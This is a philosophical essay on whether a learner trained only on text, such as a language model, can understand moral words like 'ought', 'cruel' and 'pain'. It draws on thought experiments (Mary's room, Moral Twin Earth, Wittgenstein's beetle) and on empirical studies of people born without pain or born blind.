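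On this account, a learner that can't form intentions lacks part of the meaning of "ought", however much text it has read. But a creature that had never felt pain or pleasure could still satisfy Wedgwood's rule if it could make plans and let its judgements guide them. Similarly, if a chatbot that could send emails refused to send a threatening one because it judged that it ought not to, its judgement would at least affect what it did. Whether that would count as an intention is disputable, but the rule doesn't require the chatbot to have received a threat first.

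The account also has to allow for people who know what they ought to do and don't do it. Wedgwood's does, because his rule concerns what a judgement rationally commits someone to. A smoker who thinks she ought to quit but makes no plan to do so is irrational, but she still knows what "ought" means. Chrisman has a more serious doubt. He thinks a causal link to motivation is plausible in only a small share of uses of the word, roughly when people are judging, all things considered, what they themselves should do in future. It doesn't fit a sentence like "Nero ought to have been a better emperor", because nobody can plan to change the past. He finds the weaker claim that these first-person judgements commit people to acting more plausible, but he proposes that "ought" works rather like "might", by changing how a sentence puts forward its content, instead of describing anything or expressing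 a feeling. If he is right, a model could have more of the word's meaning than Wedgwood's rule suggests.

Philosophers who accept the link to planning disagree about whether moral words also refer to anything. Wedgwood thinks the rules for "ought" pick out the property that makes those rules valid. Sinclair thinks moral words are linked to states like desires, and that such an account can't plausibly be combined with reference to a robust property. In Gibbard's *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, beliefs about what to do are states of planning, or restrictions on them. On Sinclair's and Gibbard's views, it would be a mistake to look for the thing in the world to which a model should connect "ought", because the model needs a goal instead.

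"Cruel" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. A text-only learner could know well what the word describes, but would know its link to avoiding such acts, or wanting others to stop, only through sentences about what people do when they find something cruel.

### Borrowing a meaning from other speakers

Perhaps a learner doesn't need to grasp a moral word's whole role itself. Hilary Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on people who could tell the difference. Tyler Burge described a patient who thinks he has arthritis, a disease of the joints, in his thigh. The patient's belief is still about arthritis, just as the man with the wrong idea of embezzlement still has beliefs about embezzlement. If reference works this way, a model's word "cruelty" could refer to cruelty through the people who wrote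 its training text.

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen make this argument for language models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, retell one of their examples. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. Still, when she repeats it to her teacher, she says something false about Peano. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, she can refer to him because she got the name from people who were already using it for him. A model also got its words from people who were already using them, so it received forms with a history of meaningful use rather than bare forms.

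Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the history is not enough without an intention. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. When he uses the name for his pet, he is not talking about the emperor. To borrow a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use the name as the people he learned it from did. Intentions also settle what ambiguous words mean. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge that she said something false, even though the sentence is true if "bat" means a cricket bat. So what she meant by "bat" seems to depend on her and not on her audience.

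They argue that models can't have such intentions, even implicit ones, partly because a model assigns the same vector to "bat" in both senses. That is true of the first vector it looks up, but it then computes others from the surrounding words, and these can differ between "a cruel jailer" and "a cruel winter". Their better argument is that training teaches a model only to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. They conclude that its output has no meaning except what readers give it. They accept that readers can still gain knowledge from it, so their view doesn't imply that a chatbot will be wrong about cruelty. Their view applies to "bat" as much as to "cruel", as does Harnad's view that understanding is partly a feeling.

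Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its members wrote exactly the same texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights. This extends the swapped pairs to a whole language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the example against the suggestion that models preserve meaning somewhat as photocopiers do, and it does show that no one could tell from the inside of the model which language it had learned. But it shouldn't worry anyone who agrees with Putnam, since he argued that two speakers could be exactly alike inside and refer to different things. He would expect the English model's "harm" and the English* model's "harm" to differ, because the words came from different communities.

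Moral words raise a further difficulty of their own. Putnam could rely on botanists, and Burge's patient could rely on his doctor, but it is less obvious whom a speaker relies on for the meaning of "cruel". People who disagree about whether boarding schools are cruel have no expert whose verdict both sides would accept. Perhaps deference requires only a community that mostly uses the word competently. A model could then defer about cruelty, but the people it relied on would disagree with one another, and it would still need some way to tell which of them were mistaken.

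### Moral Twin Earth

Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its lakes, which people there also call "water", is not H₂O but another substance, XYZ. If an Earth chemist says "Water is H₂O" and a Twin Earth chemist says "Water is not H₂O", they aren't contradicting each other, because they mean different liquids. What a word refers to depends on what its users have been in contact with.

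In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons asked whether moral words work like "water". Some moral realists had proposed that "wrong" refers to whatever property causally regulates how people use it. Horgan and Timmons imagined a Moral Twin Earth where a different property does this. On Earth, say, people's use of "wrong" ultimately depends on an act's consequences, while their twins, who feel guilt more readily and sympathy less, use it according to whether the act breaks certain rules. An Earthling says that it wasn't wrong to tell a lie that spared a family grief, and a twin says that it was. It seems that they disagree and would go on arguing if they met, whereas if "wrong" worked like "water", they would just mean different things by it. So causal contact with a property doesn't appear to give "wrong" its meaning. The two speakers do share a use for the word, which is to settle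 how to act and what to hold against people.

Not everyone has this intuition, and a realist can insist that the Earthling and the twin only seem to disagree. But suppose the intuition is right, and consider two text-only models, one trained on each planet's writing, that give opposite verdicts on the lie. If causal links were enough to determine what moral words refer to, the models' words would refer to different properties and the models would not disagree. If disagreement instead requires a shared practical use, it is still unclear whether they disagree, because neither model has to decide whether to lie to anyone.

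This doesn't refute the reply from deference, though. A model's word "wrong" would depend on two links, one between the human community and whatever the word is about, and one between the model and that community. Horgan and Timmons's example threatens a causal account of the first link. It leaves open whether a speaker can take over a word from other people along with whatever meaning they have given it. A teenager who says "I know it's wrong, I just don't care" seems to do that, and her parents can disagree with her about what is wrong even though judging something wrong doesn't motivate her. But she does plan around other judgements, such as that she ought to be home before her parents notice, so she knows from her own experience what it is for an "ought" to settle what she does. A model that has never planned anything would have to take over that part of the meaning as well.

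## The person who feels pain for the first time

Someone who had never been hurt could also pick up the word "pain" from other people and read everything they have written about it. Philosophers usually use a thought experiment about colour, published by Frank Jackson in 1982, to examine what she would still be missing.

In Jackson's thought experiment, Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about seeing colour, including what happens in people's eyes and brains when they look at a tomato and call it red. Jackson thought it obvious that when she left the room and saw a ripe tomato, she would learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts aren't physical, and that physicalism, the view that all facts are physical, is false.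 *Can Neuroscientists Test a New Physicalist Mind/Body View* objects that this argument assumes that knowing what an experience is like isn't a kind of physical knowledge. But a physicalist can agree that the television couldn't have given Mary whatever she gets from seeing the tomato, which is the point that matters for a learner from text.

### Learning that pain is bad

Seeing red doesn't teach Mary that anything is good or bad. Kahane (2010), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, asked what would happen if the new experience were pain. As Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, summarises his answer, the person would learn what pain is like, and she would also learn why it is bad and why we should not inflict it on others. The argument runs roughly as follows:

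1. Someone who has never felt pain could know everything about it except how it feels, including what it does to the body and how badly people want it to stop.
2. When she first feels pain, she learns that it is bad and that she has a reason to make it stop.
3. She could not have worked this out from what she knew before.
4. According to internalism, her reasons depend on her motives, and she could have known about those before.
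5. So internalism can't explain what she learns.

Kahane argued against internalist theories of practical reason. In Bernard Williams's version, which Robertson quotes, a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of her motives. On this view, a thirsty man has a reason to drink, but a man has no reason to visit his sick mother if visiting her would serve none of his motives.

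An internalist will point out that a woman who burns her hand has a reason to move it because she desperately wants the pain to stop. But any doctor could have told her beforehand that she would want this, so if she still learns something about her reasons from the burn, it must be something else. The internalist can reply that she learns only how it feels to want something that badly, and that "So this is bad" adds nothing to it. The argument therefore depends on premises 2 and 3, which someone who has felt pain may find obvious without being able to prove them to anyone else.

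In *Metaethical Experientialism*, Lee claims that anyone who knows what extreme pain is like is in a position to know that it is bad. He invites doubters to press a hand against a hot skillet and think about it. He also imagines a "hedonic invert", whose burns hurt as much as anyone's but who believes, because of how the pain feels, that it is good. Philosophers have defended the possibility of perfectly rational people with horrible moral views, such as that killing for fun is permissible, but as far as Lee knows, nobody has defended the possibility of a perfectly rational hedonic invert. He thinks this is because the invert already has the evidence that pain is bad and draws the opposite conclusion from it.

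The learner who knew "harm", "help", "blame" and "praise" only from four sentences could not tell from the relations between the words which pair was the bad one. If Lee is right, she could learn this from a single burn, provided that somebody said "harm" at the time. But Lee assumes that how an experience feels settles only whether the experience is good or bad. She would not learn from the burn whether a doctor may hurt a child to set a broken arm. Kahane makes the stronger claim that we also learn from first pain not to inflict it on others, which seems to need another premise about why other people's pain should matter to her.

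### Learning why people avoid it

Mørch thinks that feeling pain for the first time also teaches someone why people do in fact avoid pain, which isn't a question about values. In her version, Mary was born unable to feel pain, invents a cure, and then burns her hand. She already knew that people try to avoid pain, but now she thinks she understands why. Her explanation, that they avoid it because it feels like this, seems to leave no further question. Most explanations do leave one. A chemist can explain a law of chemistry by laws of physics, but nobody can say why the most basic laws of physics hold.

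Mørch adds a less educated character, Maya, who has never read that people avoid pain. When Maya steps on a nail, she can predict at once, without watching anyone, that she and everyone else will try to avoid this feeling unless they have a reason to put up with it. A learner from text can predict this only from the many reports it has read of people avoiding pain. It will still predict it very well, and if someone asks why people avoid pain, it can answer that pain hurts. So if Mørch is right that such a learner doesn't really understand why, its answers may never show this.

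Some pains would not teach these lessons. People with pain asymbolia, a neurological condition, say they feel pain but don't mind it. Jonathan Mitchell observes in *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?* that such pains don't seem bad in themselves for the people who have them. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that pain is bad only because people dislike it. Kahane argues in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience* that this doesn't follow, and that even if pain is bad only when people dislike it, it may still be bad because of how it feels.

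If Mary's first pain didn't bother her, she would not learn from it that pain is bad. She must learn that from the unpleasantness, and people find many things unpleasant besides injuries. A woman who had never cut or burned herself but had once been horribly seasick might already know that an experience can be bad in itself. Someone would only have to tell her that a burn is worse. So the argument supports, at most, a requirement to have felt something unpleasant, and real people who have never felt pain may still meet it.

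### Whether a sadist can understand suffering

A cruel man could accept all this about his own pain and enjoy other people's pain precisely because it is bad for them. In *Suffering is bad*, Gularte (2023) argues that such a man can't fully understand what he is enjoying. Gularte defines suffering as a whole experience with a particular degree of emotional unpleasantness. People who like certain physical pains are not counterexamples, because to the extent that they like them, they aren't suffering.

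Gularte starts with a person's own suffering. Suppose a widow comes to welcome her grief just for the way it feels, while she is feeling it. Welcoming it is pleasant, which makes the whole experience less unpleasant, so what she welcomes is no longer the grief she began with. The same would happen if she became indifferent to it. Gularte concludes that people can only be against their own suffering, just as it is. He thinks being against it doesn't make it worse, because suffering already includes an aversion to itself. The widow can still value her grief for some other reason, for instance as a sign that she loved her husband.

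Gularte next argues that fully understanding another person's suffering means representing it with an experience of the same kind, such as a vivid memory. His example borrows characters from the Book of Job. Job bites into a mealy apple. Eliphaz remembers what a mealy apple feels like in the mouth and tells himself, in words, that Job is having that type of experience. Bildad imagines Job's own mouthful, as people do when they are absorbed in a biography. Gularte thinks that Eliphaz knows the type of experience but grasps only abstractly that somebody is having it. If Bildad imagines Job's suffering in the same way, an experience of suffering is present in his own mind, and he too can only be against it.

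This is supposed to rule out an ideal version of the emperor Caligula, who enjoys his victims' suffering more the better he understands it. If he imagines a man's agony accurately and enjoys it, the agony and the enjoyment are parts of one state of mind, which is less unpleasant overall than what the man is going through. Caligula therefore misunderstands the man's suffering. If a sealed-off part of his mind does the imagining, only that part, and not Caligula himself, understands the suffering.

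But Caligula might alternate, imagining the rack for a minute and hating it, then enjoying the thought of it over dinner. Gularte would answer that at dinner Caligula no longer fully understands, because full understanding lasts only as long as the experience or a vivid memory of it. He argues for this by using Mary again. Once she is back in her room after seeing a blue sky, Gularte thinks, she understands blue less well whenever she isn't picturing it, even if she could picture it at will. He admits that this premise probably needs more support than any other, and it has odd results. It implies that a nurse who once had kidney stones doesn't fully understand the pain of a patient who has them while she is hurrying to fetch his morphine. If pleasant feelings dilute what she imagines, her relief at finding the morphine makes her understanding worse.

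So the nurse and Caligula both fall short of full understanding. Gularte can say they differ because, with full understanding, the nurse could keep her attitude but Caligula would have to give his up. That may be true, but Caligula at dinner could know as much about suffering as the nurse does on an ordinary day, and that knowledge hasn't made him kind.

Atiq, in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, defends a similar view with a lower standard. He is responding to Sharon Street, who asked exactly what mistake a person makes when he sees other people's suffering as counting for nothing. Atiq answers that such a person lacks acquaintance with the suffering, a kind of knowledge that consists in experiencing a thing rather than believing truths about it. He accepts that nobody can be directly acquainted with someone else's suffering. The distress people feel when they empathise is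 as close as they can get, and they can end it by looking away. Atiq thinks that people who help instead of looking away show a kind of intellectual courage, much like people who resist wishful thinking.

People who have suffered fail to meet both philosophers' standard most of the time, yet they still have the concept of suffering. The philosophers' arguments are therefore better suited to explaining why people care, or fail to, than what it takes to learn the word.

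### An ability instead of a fact

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought that Mary learns no fact when she sees the tomato and gains only abilities, such as the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red. Someone who feels pain for the first time would likewise become able to recognise and imagine pain. If she gains only these abilities, she learns no new fact about what is bad, and internalists have nothing left to explain.

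Mørch replies that this doesn't account for Mary's new understanding of why people avoid pain. An ability to imagine pain would explain their behaviour only if something about pain explained it. Lewis could perhaps say that it only seems to Mary that she has an explanation, because she now wants to avoid pain herself and finds it natural that others do.

This reply helps the internalist, but it doesn't obviously help a learner from text. Mastering a concept partly means having certain abilities, so a learner who can't imagine pain might not fully master the concept. A nurse who can imagine how it will feel to have a dressing changed may be better at deciding whether to give a painkiller first. But a nurse who can't imagine it could ask the patient, or look up how much it hurt other people. If those methods work as well, lacking the ability makes little difference to how she applies the concept.

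### Whether Mary had the concept already

Other physicalists say that Mary already knew the fact but learns to think about it with a new concept, one that only people who have seen red can have. Derek Ball denies that such concepts exist. While she is still in her room, Mary can wonder what it is like to see red. When she sees the tomato and says "So that's what it's like", she answers that earlier question, and she could hardly have asked it without the concept. Ball thinks she already had the concept by deferring to the people outside. Similarly, a person who has never been in pain can wonder whether childbirth hurts more than a kidney stone.

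Torin Alter and Gabriel Rabin have replied that Mary possessed the concept in her room but had not mastered it. This makes her resemble the man who thought that embezzlement was any theft from an office. But he makes mistakes because of his poor grasp, and a lawyer could correct them in a sentence. Mary has instruments, so she may make no mistakes about what is red, and no amount of talking will supply what she lacks. If we defined mastery to include knowing what the relevant experience is like, it would follow that nobody can master "pain" without having felt it, but we would learn nothing from this about how well a person can apply the word or explain it.

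Lee gives a better reason to think the gap matters. He describes a concept of pain that covers only what pain does, such as making people cry out and pull away. Someone with this concept could think about pain, but arguably could not know that pain is bad just from having the concept. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) agrees that a being that had never felt pain would not fully possess the concept, but she says that nobody fully possesses any concept. She thinks such a being could have every other part of the concept, and that this would be enough for it to know its obligations.

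### The beetle in the box

Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether the feeling of pain has anything to do with the meaning of the word. Suppose everyone has a box that nobody else can look into, and everyone calls the thing in their own box a "beetle". People might have different things in their boxes, or nothing at all, and still use the word with one another in the same way, so their common use of it can't depend on what is in the boxes. Wittgenstein thought that if we treat "pain" as the name of a private object of this kind, the object is also irrelevant to the word's meaning. The word would get its meaning from public activities like complaining, comforting people and calling doctors, and a learner who had never felt pain could pick that up.

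Many people still think of pain as something only its owner can inspect. Hacker, in *Of Knowledge and of Knowing That Someone Is in Pain*, describes the standard explanation of why we accept what people tell us about their own minds, which is that they have privileged access through a sort of inner sense. Wittgenstein suggested a different account, in which adults teach a child who falls over and cries to say "It hurts", and the words gradually replace the crying. On this account, the public use of "pain" includes expressing one's own pain, which a learner who never hurts can't do. It can say "That must hurt" at the right moments, but if it says "It hurts", the words aren't replacing a natural expression of pain.

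Wittgenstein's beetle example therefore supports the case for learning from text only where the pain is someone else's, though most moral judgements about pain concern other people. It also does not refute Kahane's argument, because what a person learns from her first burn could be important without being part of what "pain" means.

### Hearing that pain is bad

A simpler objection to premise 3 is that Mary could have read that pain is bad. Semler thinks a being with no feelings could know that people in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is bad. People seem to learn such things from each other. A man who has never had a migraine can learn that migraines are bad from his wife, who gets them.

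A defender of the argument can say that Mary would know that pain is bad but not why. She can learn from a label that arsenic is poisonous, and a chemist can explain why. But the explanation of why pain is bad is supposed to end with "because it feels like this", and she can't be told what "this" is. Semler responds by drawing on Alison Hills's account, in which understanding why something is so consists of abilities such as following an explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. Someone who had never felt pain could explain that surgery without anaesthetic is bad because it hurts terribly, and could infer that it is bad for dogs too. If understanding requires more than these abilities, it seems to require acquaintance with pain, and nobody disputes that this requires feeling pain.

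The argument may still show that testimony about the badness of pain depends on someone having suffered, since people can pass on knowledge only if somebody had it to begin with. If Kahane is right, a community in which nobody had ever felt anything unpleasant could not have discovered that pain is bad, and a learner could not get this knowledge from its books. A model trained on human writing is in a much better position, because it was written by people who have been hurt, and the model may be able to learn from them that pain is bad without having suffered itself.

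### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies", after philosophers' imagined zombies. According to Semler, she argues that without sentience they lack autonomy and can't respond to moral reasons, because an agent has to feel the pull of such reasons. Kenneth Himma and Raffaele Rodogno also tie moral agency to consciousness. Himma holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, and Rodogno holds that only someone who has experienced moral emotions can understand what "morally wrong" means. Rodogno compares a being without moral emotions to a blind person with a device that reads the frequency of light. The blind person could make most of the inferences that sighted people make about colours, but would not grasp why some colours make people feel calm.

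Semler answers that the blind person can learn that blue calms people, and can guess that red suggests anger because of blood and fire. She replies to Véliz that people sometimes decide rightly while feeling no pull toward the right choice, or even a pull toward the wrong one. Her own example is Aleks, whose quickest way home would injure a bystander. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice that this route would injure someone, count that against taking it, and be ready to decide differently if the facts were different. Semler thinks a being could do this without feeling anything. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that an agent can be autonomous without being a welfare subject, meaning something whose life can go well or badly for it.

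Kahane's argument doesn't settle this dispute, because if it succeeds it supports only one of the five versions of the experience requirement, the claim that a learner who has never suffered can't know that suffering is bad. Given the reply from testimony, even this claim probably has to be about first-hand knowledge. The argument assumes that the person could already refer to pain and think about it, and it supports a requirement for mastery only if mastery includes this first-hand knowledge. Gularte claims that full understanding would make anyone care, but this doesn't show that caring requires full understanding. A person who had never suffered might still care about suffering because of how her parents raised her.

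Véliz's conclusion follows from Kahane's only if moral agents must know for themselves that pain is bad. This premise has some merit, since a machine that relies on what people say about pain will probably share their mistakes, such as a widespread belief that boiling lobsters doesn't hurt them. But a cook who has often scalded her hand could make the same mistake, because she learned from the scalds that the feeling is bad, not whether lobsters have it.

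## People born without pain or without sight

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, an extremely rare condition, are born unable to feel pain, including pain from burns, other injuries and inflammation (Schon, Parker and Woods, 2018, *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*). Unlike the person in Kahane's argument, they haven't learned every other fact about pain. They learn the word "pain" from the people around them, as other children do, but never feel any pain they could use it to describe.

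Geneticists studied six people from three families in northern Pakistan who were born unable to feel pain. None of them knew what pain felt like, but the older ones knew which actions should cause it, and they would act hurt after a football tackle. To do this convincingly, a player has to know which tackles hurt, how a hurt player behaves, and how a referee will interpret that behavior.

Paul, a man with the condition who appears in Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, is less confident. As a child he once broke his own fingers because his parents wouldn't let him have crisps before dinner. He says he finds it hard to show empathy to someone in pain, and hard to understand pain "when you don't feel it yourself". A person could have either of these difficulties without the other.

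### Judging other people's injuries

In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) compared twelve patients with a control group who felt pain normally. According to the blog post *Misery and Empathy* (2006), the patients showed no discomfort at prolonged pinpricks or at temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius.

They judged other people's pain in three ways. They filled in a questionnaire about imaginary situations, such as getting a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated the pain in each from 1 to 10. They looked at faces and said whether they saw pain in them. They also watched clips of accidents from Stupidvideos.com, including a gymnast falling from a bar and a boxer badly straining his ankle, and rated how much each accident hurt. The clips didn't show the victims' faces and had no audible cries.

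The patients answered the questionnaire and judged the faces much as the controls did. They gave the accidents lower ratings, disagreed more with one another about them, and found them less upsetting to watch.

Patients have less to work out when they answer the questionnaire than when they watch the clips. Anyone who has heard people talk about dentists knows that drilling without a painkiller is terrible, but people rarely talk about falling forwards on a treadmill, as someone does in another of the clips. A patient has to work out from the fall itself how much it hurt. A learner from text would have a similar task if it read an exact description of what one person did to another, with no mention of pain or tears. If it underestimated the pain, it would probably also underestimate how cruel the act was.

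This is a real but narrow shortfall in mastery, since the patients did about as well as anyone when they could see a face. With only twelve patients, though, the study could have missed a modest difference there. Calling it a shortfall also assumes that the controls judged the pain of the accidents correctly, and nobody asked the gymnast how much the accident hurt. People who imagine an accident happening to themselves may exaggerate the pain. But the patients' ratings were also more scattered, which is harder to explain if the controls were simply exaggerating.

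The patients scored no lower than the controls on a measure of emotional empathy, the tendency to feel what other people feel. Patients who scored higher also saw more pain in the faces and the accidents, but there was no such link among the controls. Danziger and colleagues conclude that a person doesn't need a normal experience of pain to perceive it in others and feel for them. But they think someone without that experience may greatly underestimate other people's pain when emotional cues are missing, unless he has enough empathy to compensate.

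If Danziger and colleagues are right, a torturer who had never felt pain would be less effective, because he would need some sympathy to judge how much his victim was suffering. But the causation might run the other way, and the patients who understood pain better might have been more moved by it as a result.

### Brain scans of people who feel no pain

One popular explanation of empathy for pain is that seeing someone hurt activates the observer's own pain system, which simulates the injury. If so, people without a working pain system should respond weakly. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a test of this by Danziger and colleagues, who scanned thirteen such patients and thirteen controls as they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. In both groups, activity increased in parts of the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, regions that researchers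 associate with pain. Danziger told Science News in *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* that his team had expected a huge difference between the groups.

*The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* (Riečanský and Lamm, 2019) cites a study in which people born without pain received stimuli that other people find painful. The brain regions associated with pain responded normally, but the patients felt no pain. Activity in these regions is therefore poor evidence that anyone is in pain, including these patients when they see someone hurt. Danziger's team suggested that the activity may instead reflect how emotionally unpleasant the scene is.

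The groups differed in other ways. Greater activity in these regions was associated with greater physical arousal in the controls but not in the patients. Patients with higher empathy scores showed more activity in regions along the middle of the brain that help with taking another person's perspective, but controls with higher scores did not. Danziger said the patients' empathy was "far from automatic", but he couldn't rule out some automatic matching elsewhere in the brain, because bone interferes with scans of the amygdala, a region important for emotion.

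Newton (2013), in *Walking a fine line*, concludes from these studies that doctors should be able to feel for patients whose pain they have never had. Most doctors have had very few of the illnesses they treat, but a doctor who has never had a kidney stone has usually had a toothache, so she has something to compare it with.

Danziger and his colleagues suggest that the people in their study also understood physical pain by comparison, drawing on emotional pain such as grief or being left out, which involves some of the same brain regions. *Tension type headache as unique pain* (2009), a case report, describes a patient who had never felt pain before and who experienced grief after a death as a headache. If patients generally understand the pain of a broken leg by comparing it with grief, the studies show only that they don't need to have felt physical pain. They may still need to have felt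 something unpleasant, and Kahane's argument could establish at most that they do.

### Dulling pain for an hour

Other researchers have temporarily made healthy people less sensitive to pain to see whether they also respond less to other people's pain. Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, used hypnosis to reduce pain in volunteers' right hands and analysed brain scans from seventeen of them. Under hypnosis, heat had to be about 1.3 degrees higher on average before it hurt.

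The volunteers also looked at photographs of hands in surgical settings. Normally, the insula, the amygdala and several other regions were more active when the photographs showed painful situations. Under hypnosis, this difference disappeared in the regions associated with pain. The volunteers still responded to rare, unexpected pictures, so they weren't just drowsy. But they only had to press a button when they saw a left hand, so the experiment didn't show whether they thought the injuries hurt any less.

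Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, gave people a placebo and told them it was a painkiller. Compared with people who took no pill, they rated another person's pain lower, found it less unpleasant to witness, and showed less activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex. Naltrexone, which blocks the effects of the body's own opioids, undid the change. Rütgen and colleagues concluded that empathy for pain is "grounded in self pain", meaning that it uses some of the same processes as one's own pain, not that a person who has never felt pain could not understand the word.

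Later results from the same laboratory in Vienna are less clear. Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect*, found that a placebo painkiller changed how people responded to unpleasant touch as well as to pain. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, put a fake anaesthetic gel on people's right hands and studied the 45 for whom it worked. If people simulate the particular injury they see, pictures of injured right hands should have affected them less than pictures of injured left hands. Neither their ratings nor their brain activity showed this difference, although an unplanned analysis suggested that the gel had a general effect on empathy.

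Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, let volunteers make a physical effort to reduce someone else's pain. The 45 people on a placebo painkiller made less effort than 45 controls, and chose to help less often at the lowest level of help. But this time the groups didn't differ in empathy.

People who believe they have taken a painkiller may expect things to hurt less in general, which could affect how they rate other people's pain. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to avoid this problem. Their 35 volunteers took naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another, and thought that both were meant to improve the brain scans. The researchers expected naltrexone to make electric shocks more painful. Instead, volunteers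 on naltrexone rated the shocks as slightly less painful and found it slightly less unpleasant to watch another person apparently receiving them. Their ratings of how much the shocks hurt that person did not change significantly.

These effects were small and in the opposite direction from the prediction. Braunstein and colleagues also note that the placebo studies all come from their own laboratory and need independent replication, though another group found similar effects with paracetamol. If the naltrexone result holds up, dulling a person's pain mainly affects how much other people's pain upsets her, and has less effect on her judgement of how much they are hurting.

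These results seem to conflict with the studies of patients. If an hour of reduced pain weakens the response to other people's pain, a lifetime without pain should nearly abolish it. Braboszcz and colleagues suggest that the patients respond by a different means, deliberately taking the other person's perspective. The patients' brains may also have developed differently. Riečanský and Lamm think that patients have learned which things count as painful, probably by association.

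There is some evidence that people can also understand someone else's pain by inference. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) cites a review of research on people born without a limb. When these people see someone else hurt the limb they lack, they seem to infer what that person is feeling, and only brain regions involved in emotion respond.

The two sets of results don't really conflict. If the lights go out in a kitchen, a sighted cook struggles while a blind cook carries on as before, so the sighted cook relies on sight even though cooking doesn't require it. Similarly, the hypnosis and placebo studies suggest that people who feel pain rely partly on their own pain systems when they respond to others. This goes beyond Trott's weak version of the simulation idea, which is only that simulation happens. But the patients are evidence against the strong version, at least for physical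 pain, because they judge many cases correctly without being able to simulate the pain.

The hypnosis and placebo studies also provide little evidence about how people learn the concept of pain. A hypnotised volunteer has already had decades of stubbed toes and headaches, and she still knows what "pain" means when her hand goes numb.

### What people born blind know about looks

Researchers have examined the vocabulary of people born blind in much more detail. John Locke described a studious blind man who, after much inquiry, claimed to understand what scarlet was and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought words could not give the idea of a colour to someone who had never seen one. The cognitive neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues have tested how much words can teach people born blind.

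In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) asked 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people how similar various verbs were in meaning. For verbs of seeing, the two groups' answers were indistinguishable. Blind people, like sighted people, distinguished "stare" from "peek" by how long and intense the look is, and verbs for giving off light by brightness and steadiness, so "blaze" differed from both "glow" and "flash". The blind participants agreed with one another about verbs of touch and sound more than the sighted participants did.

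An earlier study, *Language and Experience* (1985), shows how a blind child may start learning such words. Landau and Gleitman described Kelli, a girl blind from infancy. When told to look up, she raised her hands, while sighted children wearing blindfolds turned their faces upwards. She took "look" to mean exploring with her hands when it applied to her, but she had also learned that other people could see things without touching them.

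*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer, Bedny and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to know the usual colours of particular objects, such as yellow for bananas and red for stop signs. But the two groups gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. Both expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and they made similar inferences about objects invented for the study. Someone who reasons that polar bears must be black to absorb the limited sunlight is wrong about their fur but understands that dark surfaces absorb more light.

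In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people tasks such as ordering animals by size and sorting them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour.

This is odd if blind people learn what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to put into words. The pattern of errors suggests that blind people often infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, they inferred that bats have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. An elephant's colour is hard to infer this way, because nothing about being an elephant obviously requires it to be grey.

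Blind people may not use colour to compare objects even when they know the objects' colours. In *Effect of congenital blindness on the semantic representation of some everyday concepts*, Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007) repeatedly gave people three items and asked which was the odd one out. With fruit and vegetables, colour influenced sighted people's choices but not those of blind people, including blind people who could say what colour the items were.

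Moral understanding seems to depend more on explanations than on facts like the colour of bananas, and these studies suggest that people can learn explanations well from talk. But how much something hurts is sometimes hard to infer, like the colour of an elephant. A paper cut hurts far more than its size suggests, and a serious wound may hurt surprisingly little at first. Someone who inferred pain from damage alone would get both wrong, which may partly explain why the pain-free patients had trouble with the accidents.

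### Neither group learns from text alone

Both groups can learn from much more than words. Blind people can feel the shape of a horse and hear how far away it is. They know faintness and intensity from sound, which may help them understand "glow" and "blaze". They can also ask a speaker what she means, and learn from whether she laughs at what they say.

People who can't feel pain can still learn that they are injured by seeing blood or finding that they can't walk on a broken leg. Gerrans quotes a report of a woman who often smelled her flesh burning before she noticed a burn. Such people have also been frightened, lonely and bored, and someone has probably comforted them when they were ill. Any of this might help them understand what a broken leg is like for someone else.

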